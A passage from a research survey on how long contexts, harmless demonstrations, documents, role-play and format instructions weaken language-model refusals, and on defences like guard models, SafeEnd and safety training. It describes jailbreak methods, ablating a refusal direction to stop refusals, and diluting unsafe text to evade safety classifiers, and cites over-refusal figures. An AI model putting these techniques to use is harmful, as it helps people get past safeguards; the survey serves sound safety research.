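Llama's behaviour shows that following the examples in a prompt involves more than one tendency. When only a quarter of the examples were harmful, the model copied the label in most of its responses but complied less often than it did with no examples.

### When training creates the effect

OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from intermediate stages of training, so Dai and Patel could see when its response to harmless examples changed. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, so 31 harmless demonstrations multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation, β₂ was −0.011, no longer distinguishable from zero. A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but left the coefficient almost unchanged.

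The fine-tuned version is the study's best example of a general compliance mode, though even there the harmless demonstrations had a modest effect. The abstract calls preference optimisation the critical stage, while the body says only that it coincides with the change. The more cautious wording is better because the comparison covers one model family and can't separate the training method from the data the developers used with it.

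*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a possible reason why training might create such a mode. The paper describes a link that passes learned internal signals, instead of text, from one model to another. After the link was trained only on harmless tasks, the probability that the receiving model would begin its response to a harmful request with a refusal fell from 0.820 to 0.289, although that model's weights did not change. The paper suggests that training on harmless tasks rewards finishing the task but not preserving refusals. When the models communicated in ordinary text, the probability was 0.841, so communication alone did not cause the drop.

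### Harmless questions and harmless skills

A smaller amount of harmless help can also make a model less forthcoming. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) studied a persuasion technique on nine commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one control condition, the model first answered a neutral question, such as what services advertising agencies offer. The user then asked which agency it thought was the most complacent about its own problems.

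All nine models answered such opinion questions less often after the neutral question than when the user asked the opinion questions directly. The average drop was 17.8 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer rate fell from 58.8% to 41.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 24.7% to 0.7%.

But these requests were harmless, and in most of the refusals Jordan examined, the model objected that an answer would be a guess, which is closer to being unable to answer than to refusing. Jordan also tried requests from publicly available safety tests that the models sometimes refused, leaving out the plainly harmful ones. With these requests, the neutral question made no difference or slightly increased compliance. The experiment gives no sign that one harmless exchange erodes refusal much, but it doesn't show what happens with a seriously harmful request.

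*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) provides a counterexample. It tested reusable "skills", which are guidance for carrying out harmless tasks. Across five underlying models, agents with these skills took more unsafe actions when the request was harmful. The paper varied which skills the agent retrieved and what they contained, and traced the effect to guidance that applied to the request. This looks more like the effect of relevant web pages than a general willingness to comply. Better instructions may also make an agent more capable of carrying out a harmful task.

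### Length as a separate cause

Kim and colleagues reached a nearly opposite conclusion from tests on older open models. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, a mixture of the two, or ordinary prose. In the Llama models, harmless exchanges generally weakened refusal more than harmful ones did. Ordinary prose also weakened it, and in the Llama 3.1 models and the largest Qwen 2.5 model it did so more than harmful exchanges. Meaningless filler could also have an effect. The researchers conclude that context length matters more than content, and that long prompts make models generally more likely to respond.

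The result for prose makes that last step doubtful. Prose contains no demonstrations, so if it weakens refusal as much as exchanges do, the likelier cause is length itself, perhaps because safety training contained few prompts that long. A long prompt could make refusal unreliable without putting the model in a helpful mode.

Kim and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. The untuned model was vulnerable to harmful examples but not to harmless ones. Tuning made it less vulnerable to harmful examples and more vulnerable to harmless ones. Together with the OLMo results, this suggests that vulnerability to harmless examples comes from post-training rather than pretraining. However, Kim and colleagues skipped the intermediate stages, and Dai and Patel had no untuned model.

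### Why the two studies disagree about Llama

Harmless examples protected Llama-3.1-8B in one study and weakened its refusal in the other, so the choice of model can't explain the whole disagreement.

The most important difference is probably the instruction at the start of the prompt. Kim and colleagues compared types of content under an instruction to behave harmfully, whereas models given a safe instruction mostly resisted all but the longest prompts. Harmless filler may therefore have weakened resistance to the harmful instruction without being enough on its own to make the model answer a harmful question. Harmful examples next to such an instruction might also make the attack more obvious, which would make harmless examples look more dangerous by comparison.

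The samples also differ in size. Kim and colleagues used 50 questions, which gives a success rate of 30% a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 1,404 questions, the margin is two to three points. Kim and colleagues repeated each test with five different orders of examples, which reduces the noise from ordering but not from the choice of questions. They also kept only questions that several models refused when given a safe instruction and no examples, so harmless examples could hardly have made the models safer under that instruction.

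Finally, the prompts differed in length. Dai and Patel cut every demonstration to 2,000 characters, so 128 of them total at most 256,000 characters, or roughly 64,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues saw a sharp loss of refusal near 128,000 tokens. Both results could be right if harmless exchanges protect Llama in moderately long conversations and refusal becomes unreliable near the context limit. Testing both kinds of instruction on the same questions at matched lengths would show whether this is so.

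### Other tests of long contexts

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a test called *LongSafety*, which is separate from Huang, Liu and colleagues' training set of the same name. It pairs 1,543 risky instructions with web documents on the same subject, averaging 5,424 words. All 16 models tested were less safe with the documents than without them. Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate fell from 74.2% to 13.4%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 89.9% to 77.7%.

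The scoring exaggerates these falls. A model had to respond safely only once for each short prompt but twice for each long one, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. If the two responses were independent, a model that was safe 89.9% of the time would be safe both times 80.8% of the time, which would account for most of Claude's fall. The same calculation lowers Llama's rate only to 55.1%, so most of its fall must have another cause.

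To find that cause, the researchers replaced the documents with unrelated ones or with equally long strings of random words. All four models in this comparison were least safe with the relevant documents. Relevance mattered considerably for the two GPT-4o models, but the Llama 3.1 models gave fairly similar results with all three kinds of text, which suggests that long text of any kind caused much of their drop in safety.

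Varying the length gave similar results. The GPT-4o models became sharply less safe with the first 500 words of relevant text and changed little after that, while the Llama models kept becoming less safe as the text grew. The Llama result supports Kim and colleagues' finding for those models, this time without an instruction to behave harmfully. However, the longer versions also contained more relevant material, so this part of the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

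Length alone has had much less effect on most newer models. As a control in their study of inferred aims, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues placed a complete harmful request inside unrelated books. On average, 15 models avoided full compliance 100% of the time with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash, which dropped to 55%, accounted for more than half of the decline. The other 14 models stayed at 89% or higher at both lengths, and GPT-5.2 and both Claude models stayed at 100%. But the longest prompts were half as long as Kim and colleagues'.

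Padding affects refusal less predictably in agents. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of random padding to harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the main text.

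Grok's lower refusal rate does not mean that it did more harm, because its performance dropped to zero on harmless tasks at the same length and collapsed on harmful tasks too. GPT-4.1-nano also became worse at harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. With contexts this long, a refusal rate can change because the model can no longer follow the task.

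Harmless text can also hide a harmful passage. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured this effect separately from the effect of length in safety classifiers, which label text instead of answering it. When they surrounded unsafe passages with harmless Wikipedia text, the share that the classifiers caught fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. When they reached the same lengths by repeating the unsafe passage, the share fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, as in Chu and colleagues' experiments with translated text. A model that answers questions may also miss a harmful request that is one line in a very long prompt. In Dai and Patel's tests, however, the final question was always a separate turn, where it was easy to find.

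### Which models fit a general compliance mode

If helping with harmless requests put models into a general compliance mode, harmless demonstrations would increase harmful compliance whatever their subject. Among Dai and Patel's four finished models, only GPT-OSS-20B showed an increase, and it was too small to matter much in practice. OLMo fits the prediction better, but only at the fine-tuned stage, before preference optimisation. Gemma 4 does not fit it, because harmless demonstrations made the model safer.

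Llama is harder to classify. Llama 2's inertia looks like a general mode, at least across tasks. Llama 3.1 became safer after harmless exchanges in moderately long prompts but less safe in Kim and colleagues' long prompts. Ordinary prose had a similar effect in those long prompts, so length better explains the decline. GPT-4o's loss of safety depended more on whether the text was relevant, which agrees with RAG-Safety-Bench, where random documents did not make models more harmful.

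None of these experiments rules out a mode that lasts only for the current task. In most of them, the harmless work or text was separate from the harmful request, but in a grounded prompt the harmful question is part of the document task, and the instruction to answer from the sources applies to it.

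## What changes inside the model

If working from documents puts a model into a distinct mode, that mode should be detectable in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B), which researchers treat as a point in space. They can then measure which way the points move when a model refuses. Behavioural tests show only that a refusal has disappeared, but activations might also show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway.

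### Reading refusal from activations

The simplest method subtracts one average from another:

r = (average activation for harmful requests) − (average activation for harmless requests)

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 128 requests of each kind. They calculated r at every layer and at each template token between the request and the response, then kept the version that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

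The other common method is a probe, a small classifier that takes one activation h and returns a probability of refusal:

P(refusal | h) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on examples of refused and answered prompts sets the weights w and the constant b.

Both methods only find correlations. Whatever separates the two sets of prompts, including their subject or style, can end up in r or w. To learn whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and see what the model does. Arditi and colleagues erased the direction by subtracting each activation's component along it:

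h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

Removing the component along r̂ (the refusal direction r, scaled to length 1) from the models' activations largely stopped them from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Adding r is a form of steering, which corresponds to a constant shift in the log odds in the Bayesian account.

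One direction was therefore enough to switch refusal off or on in these models. This result doesn't establish what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues noted that it might be harm or danger.

As *Minionese* (2026) describes, Wollschläger and colleagues later found families of directions, forming a cone, any of which could mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for eleven types of refusal. Refusals on safety or policy grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals where the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. That difference could help with grounded prompts, where researchers have had to read the responses to tell refusal from inability. But steering along the different directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, even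 though the directions were measurably distinct.

### Twelve tasks, twelve clusters

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem examined the role of the task named in the prompt. They placed harmless and harmful text in twelve task frames, including translation, sentiment analysis, message drafting and answering a question from supplied context. They then recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the final token for the resulting 3,725 prompts.

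The model's activations clustered by task frame. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how well groups of points separate. It peaked at about 0.45 for tasks, at layer 12 of 32. The score for separating refused from answered requests within a task peaked at a later layer and reached only 0.17. In the middle layers, the activations therefore differ far more by task than by whether the model will refuse.

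Harmless requests that Llama wrongly refused stayed inside their own task's cluster. At layer 12, the distance between the centres of the refused and answered groups within a task was about half the average distance between tasks.

This is a problem for any direction calculated from all the tasks pooled. Llama refused 36.7% of the harmless translation requests but only 1.6% of the harmless requests to label parts of speech, so the average of the refused requests includes many translations and hardly any part-of-speech requests. Subtracting the average of the answered requests leaves a vector that partly reflects the difference between tasks.

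In Llama, refusals of harmful requests were more uniform across tasks than over-refusals. A single direction captured 79.7% of the set of per-task directions for harmful requests, against 46.9% for over-refusal. The gap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B (78.9% against 74.6%) and Gemma-3-4B (73.5% against 67.3%). Task clusters appeared in all three models, but the evidence that the two types of refusal differ in shape comes mainly from Llama.

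The interventions on Llama fit that claim. Removing the general refusal direction cut correct refusals from 65% to 20% and wrongful ones from 55% to 25%. A method that adjusted for each task eliminated wrongful refusals but still lowered correct ones to 30%. No single component seemed to control whether the model refused. When the team replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from a prompt the model had answered, even the most influential heads reversed only 3 of 49 wrongful refusals.

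### A sketch in two dimensions

In a simplified picture, each prompt is a point on a graph, with the task on the horizontal axis and the strength of the refusal signal on the vertical axis. The model refuses any prompt above 5 on the vertical axis. A harmful question asked on its own sits at (0, 8), and a harmless one at (0, 2). Safety training has mostly used prompts at 0 on the horizontal axis.

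A document task moves both questions 6 units to the right. If it does nothing else, the harmful question ends up at (6, 8) and the model still refuses. If the task also moves both down by 4, the harmful question ends up at (6, 4) and the harmless one at (6, −2). They are as far apart as before, but the model now answers both. The task could instead move the questions close together, for example to (6, 3) and (6, 2), so that the model barely distinguishes them.

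The twelve-frame study supports the sideways movement but doesn't establish a loss of height, because it concentrates on the model refusing harmless requests rather than answering harmful ones. The frame for answering from supplied context provides especially little evidence, since Llama refused none of the 30 harmless prompts in that frame, leaving no over-refusals to analyse. The shared direction for harmful requests doesn't settle the question either, because requests in different tasks can share a direction and still lie at different heights along it.

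### Whether the model still represents the harm

Evidence on lost refusals comes from prompts other than document-grounded ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template after it. Activations at the first position grouped prompts by whether they were harmful, and those at the second grouped them by whether the model would refuse. With some jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed strong.

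These groupings are correlational, but the team also tested the directions by intervening on them. They asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence because "No" is also a way to refuse, so steering towards refusal could have produced that answer even if the model's assessment of the request had changed.

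Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, followed the signal from the request to the start of the response. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form, then placed both inside a role-play text with a persona, a scenario and instructions. Let r be the difference between the harmful and harmless averages for plain requests, and δ the same difference inside the role-play. Their score is

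ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score near 1 means the difference is about as strong as it was for plain requests, and a score near 0 means little of it remains along that direction. Where role-play removed a refusal, the difference stayed strong at the request but weakened at the tokens that introduce the response. The sketch shows this as two questions that start far apart and come together just before the model answers. Reversing selected internal changes restored refusal, so those changes were at least part of the cause.

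Role-play prompts involve a different task from document-grounded prompts but have a similar structure, with an unchanged harmful request inside harmless-looking text and instructions. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that a part of the role-play that had little effect alone could matter when the other parts were present. If documents and grounding instructions interact in the same way, experiments that change only one of them will miss some of the effect.

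The harmfulness signal may not always survive. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the response begins.

### An instruction that removes refusal

The closest test of a grounding instruction uses multiple-choice questions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without a list of four answers. The models refused some of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice versions.

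To find the cause, the team took 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended. They kept the four answer choices in the prompt and varied the instructions. With no instruction about the response format, the probability that Llama would begin with its usual first word of refusal was roughly 0.3 to 0.5. An instruction to reply with only a letter, in either the system prompt or the user's message, lowered that probability to about 0.05.

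A harmless sentence about how to respond removed most of the refusal signal, even though the question and answers stayed the same. Telling a model to write one letter makes every other opening less likely, but a grounding instruction is much less restrictive because a model told to answer from documents can still begin with "I cannot".

The activations are consistent with this, but the evidence is only correlational. At layer 11 of Llama, the team measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the refusal direction (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated). The similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that Llama usually refused and about 0.035 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. A reference set of harmful prompts scored 0.34, so the signal was fairly weak even for the open questions.

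The team then switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the refusal word rose only slightly, from below 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers barely changed it. The increase did not occur in Qwen, or when the system prompt required a letter, so these heads can explain only part of the effect.

### Attention to the request

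A long context might weaken refusal more simply, by drawing attention away from the request. Arditi and colleagues saw something like this in a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The eight attention heads that contributed most to refusal normally focused on the harmful request. When the team added a string designed to defeat refusal, these heads shifted towards the string, and the refusal signal fell to about the level for harmless requests. Random strings of the same length left the signal high. This result comes from one adversarial string on one small model, and the team observed the shift in attention but did not manipulate it.

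*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports a smaller change from ordinary-looking text. Relative attention to a harmful request fell from 0.190 to 0.158 as harmless reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens.

Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence, although it comes from safety classifiers. In their dilution tests, the input grew 128-fold, but the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell only by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 in six classifiers. When the added text consisted of copies of the unsafe passage, attention to unsafe text did not fall.

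Hiding everything except the unsafe passage raised the share of unsafe texts that the classifiers caught from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping an equal amount of random surrounding text instead lowered the share to 24.0%, so the improvement did not come from shortening the input. Multiplying the attention that a small set of heads gave to the passage by eight raised the share caught by 6.4 percentage points. Doing the same to random heads brought no improvement.

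A classifier has to find the harm somewhere in a long text, but in many grounded prompts the harmful question comes last, right before the response, where documents may be less likely to draw attention away from it. Loss of attention also doesn't readily explain why irrelevant pages didn't raise the average harm score in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. Irrelevant pages take up space too, so this explanation would require relevant pages to attract more attention than irrelevant ones.

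The safety instruction may lose its effect more easily than the request does. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a safety system prompt worked well against jailbreaks in short contexts but was worse than no safety prompt in long ones. A refusal signal that the researchers added to the activations at every token kept working in long contexts. They suspect that attention to the system prompt fades as the context gets longer, which would fit both results.

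### Drift from the assistant persona

A model might also stop refusing because it has stopped acting as an assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the model's normal persona. They called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and it measures how close a response is to that persona.

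In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models drifted away from the assistant when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature, but stayed close to it when helping with code or writing. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, which suggests that conversation length alone doesn't cause drift.

Greater drift was moderately correlated with more harmful responses. The team had models answer an unrelated question in some role, then asked a harmful one. The model's position on the axis in the first response correlated with the rate of harmful second responses at a strength of 0.39 to 0.52. Preventing activations from moving too far from the assistant's usual range cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on ordinary tests, which supports a causal link.

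Persona drift seems a poor explanation for why models stop refusing when given documents, though Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite it as background to their study of retrieval. Lu and colleagues found that requests for editing, technical explanations and other bounded tasks kept models close to the assistant persona, and that "summarizer" was among the roles most similar to it in Gemma. A model that answers a harmful question from five encyclopedia passages may still be fully in the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues did not simulate that kind of task, so this is an inference from the nearest ones they did.

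### A late fall in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and their refusal signal can disappear near the end of it. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on 256 examples to predict refusal and applied it to each token of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, in the fixed template that closes the reasoning. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

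Yin and colleagues interpret the level stretch as an intention to refuse. However, the refusals in their training data came from harmful requests and the ordinary answers from general chat, so a high score in the middle of the reasoning might mean only that the subject is harmful. In that case, the models recognised the harm throughout but never moved towards refusing. Zhao and colleagues' experiments similarly separated harmfulness from refusal.

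Switching off the 3% of attention heads that most lowered the probe's score brought the rate of harmful responses below 10%. Yin and colleagues caution that removing heads can damage other abilities. Cutting the reasoning short also reduced the drop in the probe's score and led to more refusals, so the reasoning contributed to the problem.

### Measurements on grounded prompts

Hardly any of this evidence comes from prompts with documents. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) intervened on the activations of models given retrieved text, but its aim was to stop them from refusing harmless questions when some of that text was harmful. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* measured a fall in the probability of a refusal word, but this is a change in the model's output and does not show whether the model still represented the request as harmful.

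Format instructions, role-play, diluted attention, persona drift and the late drop in refusal in reasoning models each have some support from interventions in their own settings. None of those interventions used a harmful question that a model refused when it was asked without documents but answered when documents were added.

Chowdhury and colleagues' score could help answer such questions. If the score stayed near 1 at the question and fell at the start of the response, the model would still be distinguishing harmful from harmless questions but no longer acting on the difference. If the score had already fallen at the question, the documents would have changed how the model represents the question itself. The harmless comparison questions would need the same documents and instruction, because the twelve-frame study shows that the task alone shifts the model's representation of every request.

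## Remedies and what they cost

Developers can try to preserve a model's refusals by screening the prompt before it reaches the model, adding text to the prompt, changing the model's training, or altering its activations as it runs. Each method can make a system less useful, for example by blocking harmless documents or refusing harmless questions. Researchers have measured the benefits of these methods more often than the loss of usefulness.

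### Screening documents and searches

Chu and colleagues put four filters in front of the nine models from their main experiment and asked the models to translate 94 hateful texts. Three of the filters were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and the fourth was OpenAI's Moderation API. In a second test, they mixed each hateful text with longer harmless text. The table shows the harmful response rates for Qwen3, which had the highest rates.

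| Filter | Harmful text alone | Mixed with harmless text | Mixed, but checked in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.053 | 0.936 | 0.340 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.000 | 0.979 | 0.170 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.000 | 0.787 | 0.032 |
| Moderation API | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.011 |

Qwen3 could translate only texts that passed the filter, so Llama Guard 2 must have missed at least 97.9% of the mixed inputs. Chu and colleagues write in their introduction that detection by all four filters fell by at least 0.25. That fits the results for the three Llama Guards but is hard to reconcile with those for the Moderation API. The Moderation API also had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to select the harmful texts.

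Checking the input in pieces of up to 300 words restored much of the detection, but more checks create more chances for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will block about 10% of harmless ten-piece documents (1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096). Chu and colleagues ran the filters only on inputs that contained harmful text, so they didn't measure how often harmless documents would be blocked.

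Screening documents also does little when harmless documents are enough to weaken refusal. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, removing unsafe documents barely changed their search agent's rate of harmful answers. Blocking unsafe search queries worked slightly better, lowering the rate from 32.4% to 30.5% on the benchmark questions and from 36.3% to 31.1% on StrongREJECT, with almost no loss of accuracy on trivia questions.

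### Guard models that read retrieved text

A guard model is a language model used as a filter. An input guard checks the user's question, and an output guard checks the response together with the question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieved documents can affect the results of these checks too, in tests of three versions of Llama Guard and two GPT-OSS models.

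The input guards classified 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed when the passages were present, averaged 10.9% and ranged from 3% to 24%. On average, 72% of the changes were from a correct verdict to a wrong one.

Llama Guard 4 changed the most, with a flip rate of 24%, and about 90% of its changes were for the worse. On net, it passed roughly 19 more of every 100 harmful questions as safe (24 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 19.2).

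To test the output guards, the researchers added documents to the question and left the response unchanged. The guards changed 8.4% of their verdicts on average, and 64% of the 150 changes checked by hand were for the worse. GPT-OSS-20B was the second most stable input guard but the least stable output guard, so stability in one role does not guarantee stability in the other.

A single passage, even an irrelevant one, was enough to cause many of the changes. Random passages made three of the input guards more stable and the other two less stable. Question-answering models generally kept refusing when their documents were irrelevant, so a guard may fail on a prompt that the model behind it would handle safely.

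On 1,569 harmless questions that sound dangerous, adding documents changed about 14% of the input guards' verdicts, but most of these changes were corrections. She et al. suggest that encyclopedia text pushes guards towards a verdict of "safe", which reduces false alarms but also lets more harmful questions through. A test with only harmless questions would make the added documents look like an improvement.

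Two general fixes helped only a little. Raising the reasoning effort lowered GPT-OSS-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points as an input guard and 1.5 points as an output guard. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents made most of them more stable, but for four of the five input guards, a larger share of the remaining flips was for the worse.

A simpler fix is to show the guard the question without the documents. This requires software that keeps the two apart, and the guard can't catch harmful documents, such as a burglary manual that a user wants summarised. Developers would need a separate check for the documents, and even two checks could miss a harmful aim that is clear only when the question and documents are read together.

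### Adding a check, a warning or a refusal to the prompt

Chu and colleagues also tested an instruction to check the supplied text for safety before translating it. With this instruction, the harmful response rate was below 0.050 for five of the six older models they tested. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had translated every text without it, fell to 0.277. The models' actions matched their safety classifications more than 93.5% of the time, so they rarely translated a text they had classified as harmful.

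All 94 texts in this test were hateful, so a model that refused to translate anything would have scored perfectly. The test doesn't show how often the instruction would stop a model from translating harmless text. It also counts every refusal as a success, although a content moderator may need a translation of a hateful post.

Anil and colleagues tested two prompt changes against many-shot attacks on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. Adding warnings before and after the user's text cut the success rate of an attack with 205 demonstrations from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals at the start cut it only to 54%. They did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful for harmless requests. In a 2024 summary for Anthropic, they wrote that the company had put some protections in place and was still studying how such changes affect usefulness.

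SafeEnd, a newer prompt-based defence from *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, adds one example of a harmful request and a refusal after the user's final question. The table compares how often a many-shot attack using HarmBench requests succeeds against SafeEnd and against a defence that inserts ten safe examples.

| Model | No defence | Ten safe examples | SafeEnd |
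|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

Most of the difference came from the example's position. The attack on Llama still succeeded 58.0% of the time when the same single example was at the start of the prompt, and 42.5% of the time when it was in the middle. This may be why refusals at the start had so little effect on Claude 2.0.

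Some details of the paper are doubtful. It says these results are for 32 demonstrations, but in another of its tests Qwen's success rate is 22.0% with 32 demonstrations and reaches 39.5% only with 256. It also proposes that the added example moves the model's representation of the harmful question back towards refusal. But in models that process text from left to right, such as Llama, later text can't change how earlier text is represented, so the example must work by changing what the model computes after the question.

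The measured side effects were small. Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest, and Qwen's rose from 1.6% to 3.2% on another test. Accuracy on two long-document benchmarks fell by at most 0.7 points in any of the four models. This suggests the added example does little harm to ordinary document work. The attacks in the paper were all hostile conversations, so the results don't show whether SafeEnd would restore a refusal that disappears when a model receives five encyclopedia passages.

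Changing the order of the prompt is less practical. Fetching a page before the harmful request arrived made responses somewhat less harmful, but a system usually can't choose which page to fetch until it has the question.

### Training on many-shot prompts

Ordinary safety training left the exponent of the many-shot power law unchanged, but Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the curve by training Llama-3.1-8B on many-shot prompts. The model's actual responses improved too. With 48 harmful demonstrations, the share of responses a judge model rated appropriate rose from 71% to 99% on harmful questions from a source not used in training. On the insult test, it rose from 4% to 100%.

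They also tested a change that needs no additional training. A company that hosts a model can remove the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, which forces an attacker to invent labels. With the markers removed, the model without additional training responded appropriately to at least 99% of the harmful questions, but still insulted the user in more than half of the insult tests.

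Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that stripping the markers worked partly because such a small model could not interpret the invented labels. If anything, unusual labels made Claude 2.0 slightly more vulnerable, so the method may protect larger models less.

The trained model refused fewer harmless questions than the original on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. But two judge models preferred the original model's replies in ordinary conversations, by 53% to 22% and 53% to 18%. The researchers attribute this to style, because the trained model explained less and used fewer lists. They suggest adding more ordinary conversations to the training data.

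### Training search agents

SafeSearch is also the name of Zhan and colleagues' training method for search agents. They mixed 79,168 ordinary questions with 12,204 harmful requests and used reinforcement learning. For a harmful request, the score for the final response was

- −1.5 if the response was unsafe;
- 1 to 4 if it was safe, depending on how helpful it was.

The agent also received a small reward for each safe search query and a larger penalty for each unsafe one. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses from this method and from training for accurate answers alone.

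| Model and training | Benchmark questions | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy only | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SafeSearch | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, accuracy only | 51.4 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, SafeSearch | 14.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |

The harmful requests used in training came from WildTeaming, a collection of prompts written to defeat refusal. The other two sets were new to the agents, so the improvement extended to unfamiliar questions, though it was much weaker in the smaller model. The tests did not include summarising or translating a document, so they don't show whether the training transfers between tasks.

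The larger SafeSearch agent may be safer partly because it searches less. It ran searches on 21.8% of the benchmark questions and 4.9% of the StrongREJECT questions, while the 7B agent trained only for accuracy ran them on 72.8% and 68.6%. Not searching is a sensible response to a harmful request, but it isn't possible in a RAG system that adds documents to every question. A better test for such systems would force the trained model to read documents before answering.

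Accuracy on trivia questions did not fall. The reward for helpfulness also mattered. An agent trained without either this reward or the one for safe queries gave harmful responses to 3.0% of the benchmark questions, but it learned to refuse more bluntly, and the average helpfulness of its safe responses fell from 2.69 to 1.84.

Zhan and colleagues did not test harmless questions that sound dangerous, where over-refusal is most likely. This omission matters because training a model to resist attacks can increase over-refusal. In the SafeEnd paper's tests, MUSE, a method that trains models on multi-turn attacks, cut the success of many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5% to 25.0% but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 9.0% to 28.0%.

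### Steering against over-refusal

Retrieved documents can also make a model too cautious. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* measures this with RAGRefuse, a benchmark of 2,970 prompts. Each prompt combines a harmless or harmful question with three, five or seven texts, which may be all harmless, all harmful or mixed. The texts cover medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, finance and a general category.

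Llama-3.1-8B declined 53.4% of the 263 test prompts with harmless questions. It rarely declined when all the texts were harmless. Mixing in harmful text could double the refusal rate, which rose further as the number of harmful texts grew. The effect was largest for chemistry questions. Qwen1.5-7B declined only 4.7% of the harmless questions, so the problem depends heavily on the model.

A user who asks how to store a chemical safely may get a refusal because the search engine also returned instructions for misusing it. Making the model more sensitive to harmful documents would prevent some harmful summaries, but it could also block more questions like this one. Removing harmful documents before the model reads them might reduce unnecessary refusals, even though it barely reduced harmful answers in Zhan and colleagues' tests.

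The paper's own remedy is to steer the model's activations:

v = (average for harmless questions answered with clean texts) − (average for harmless questions refused with contaminated texts)

h′ = h + αv

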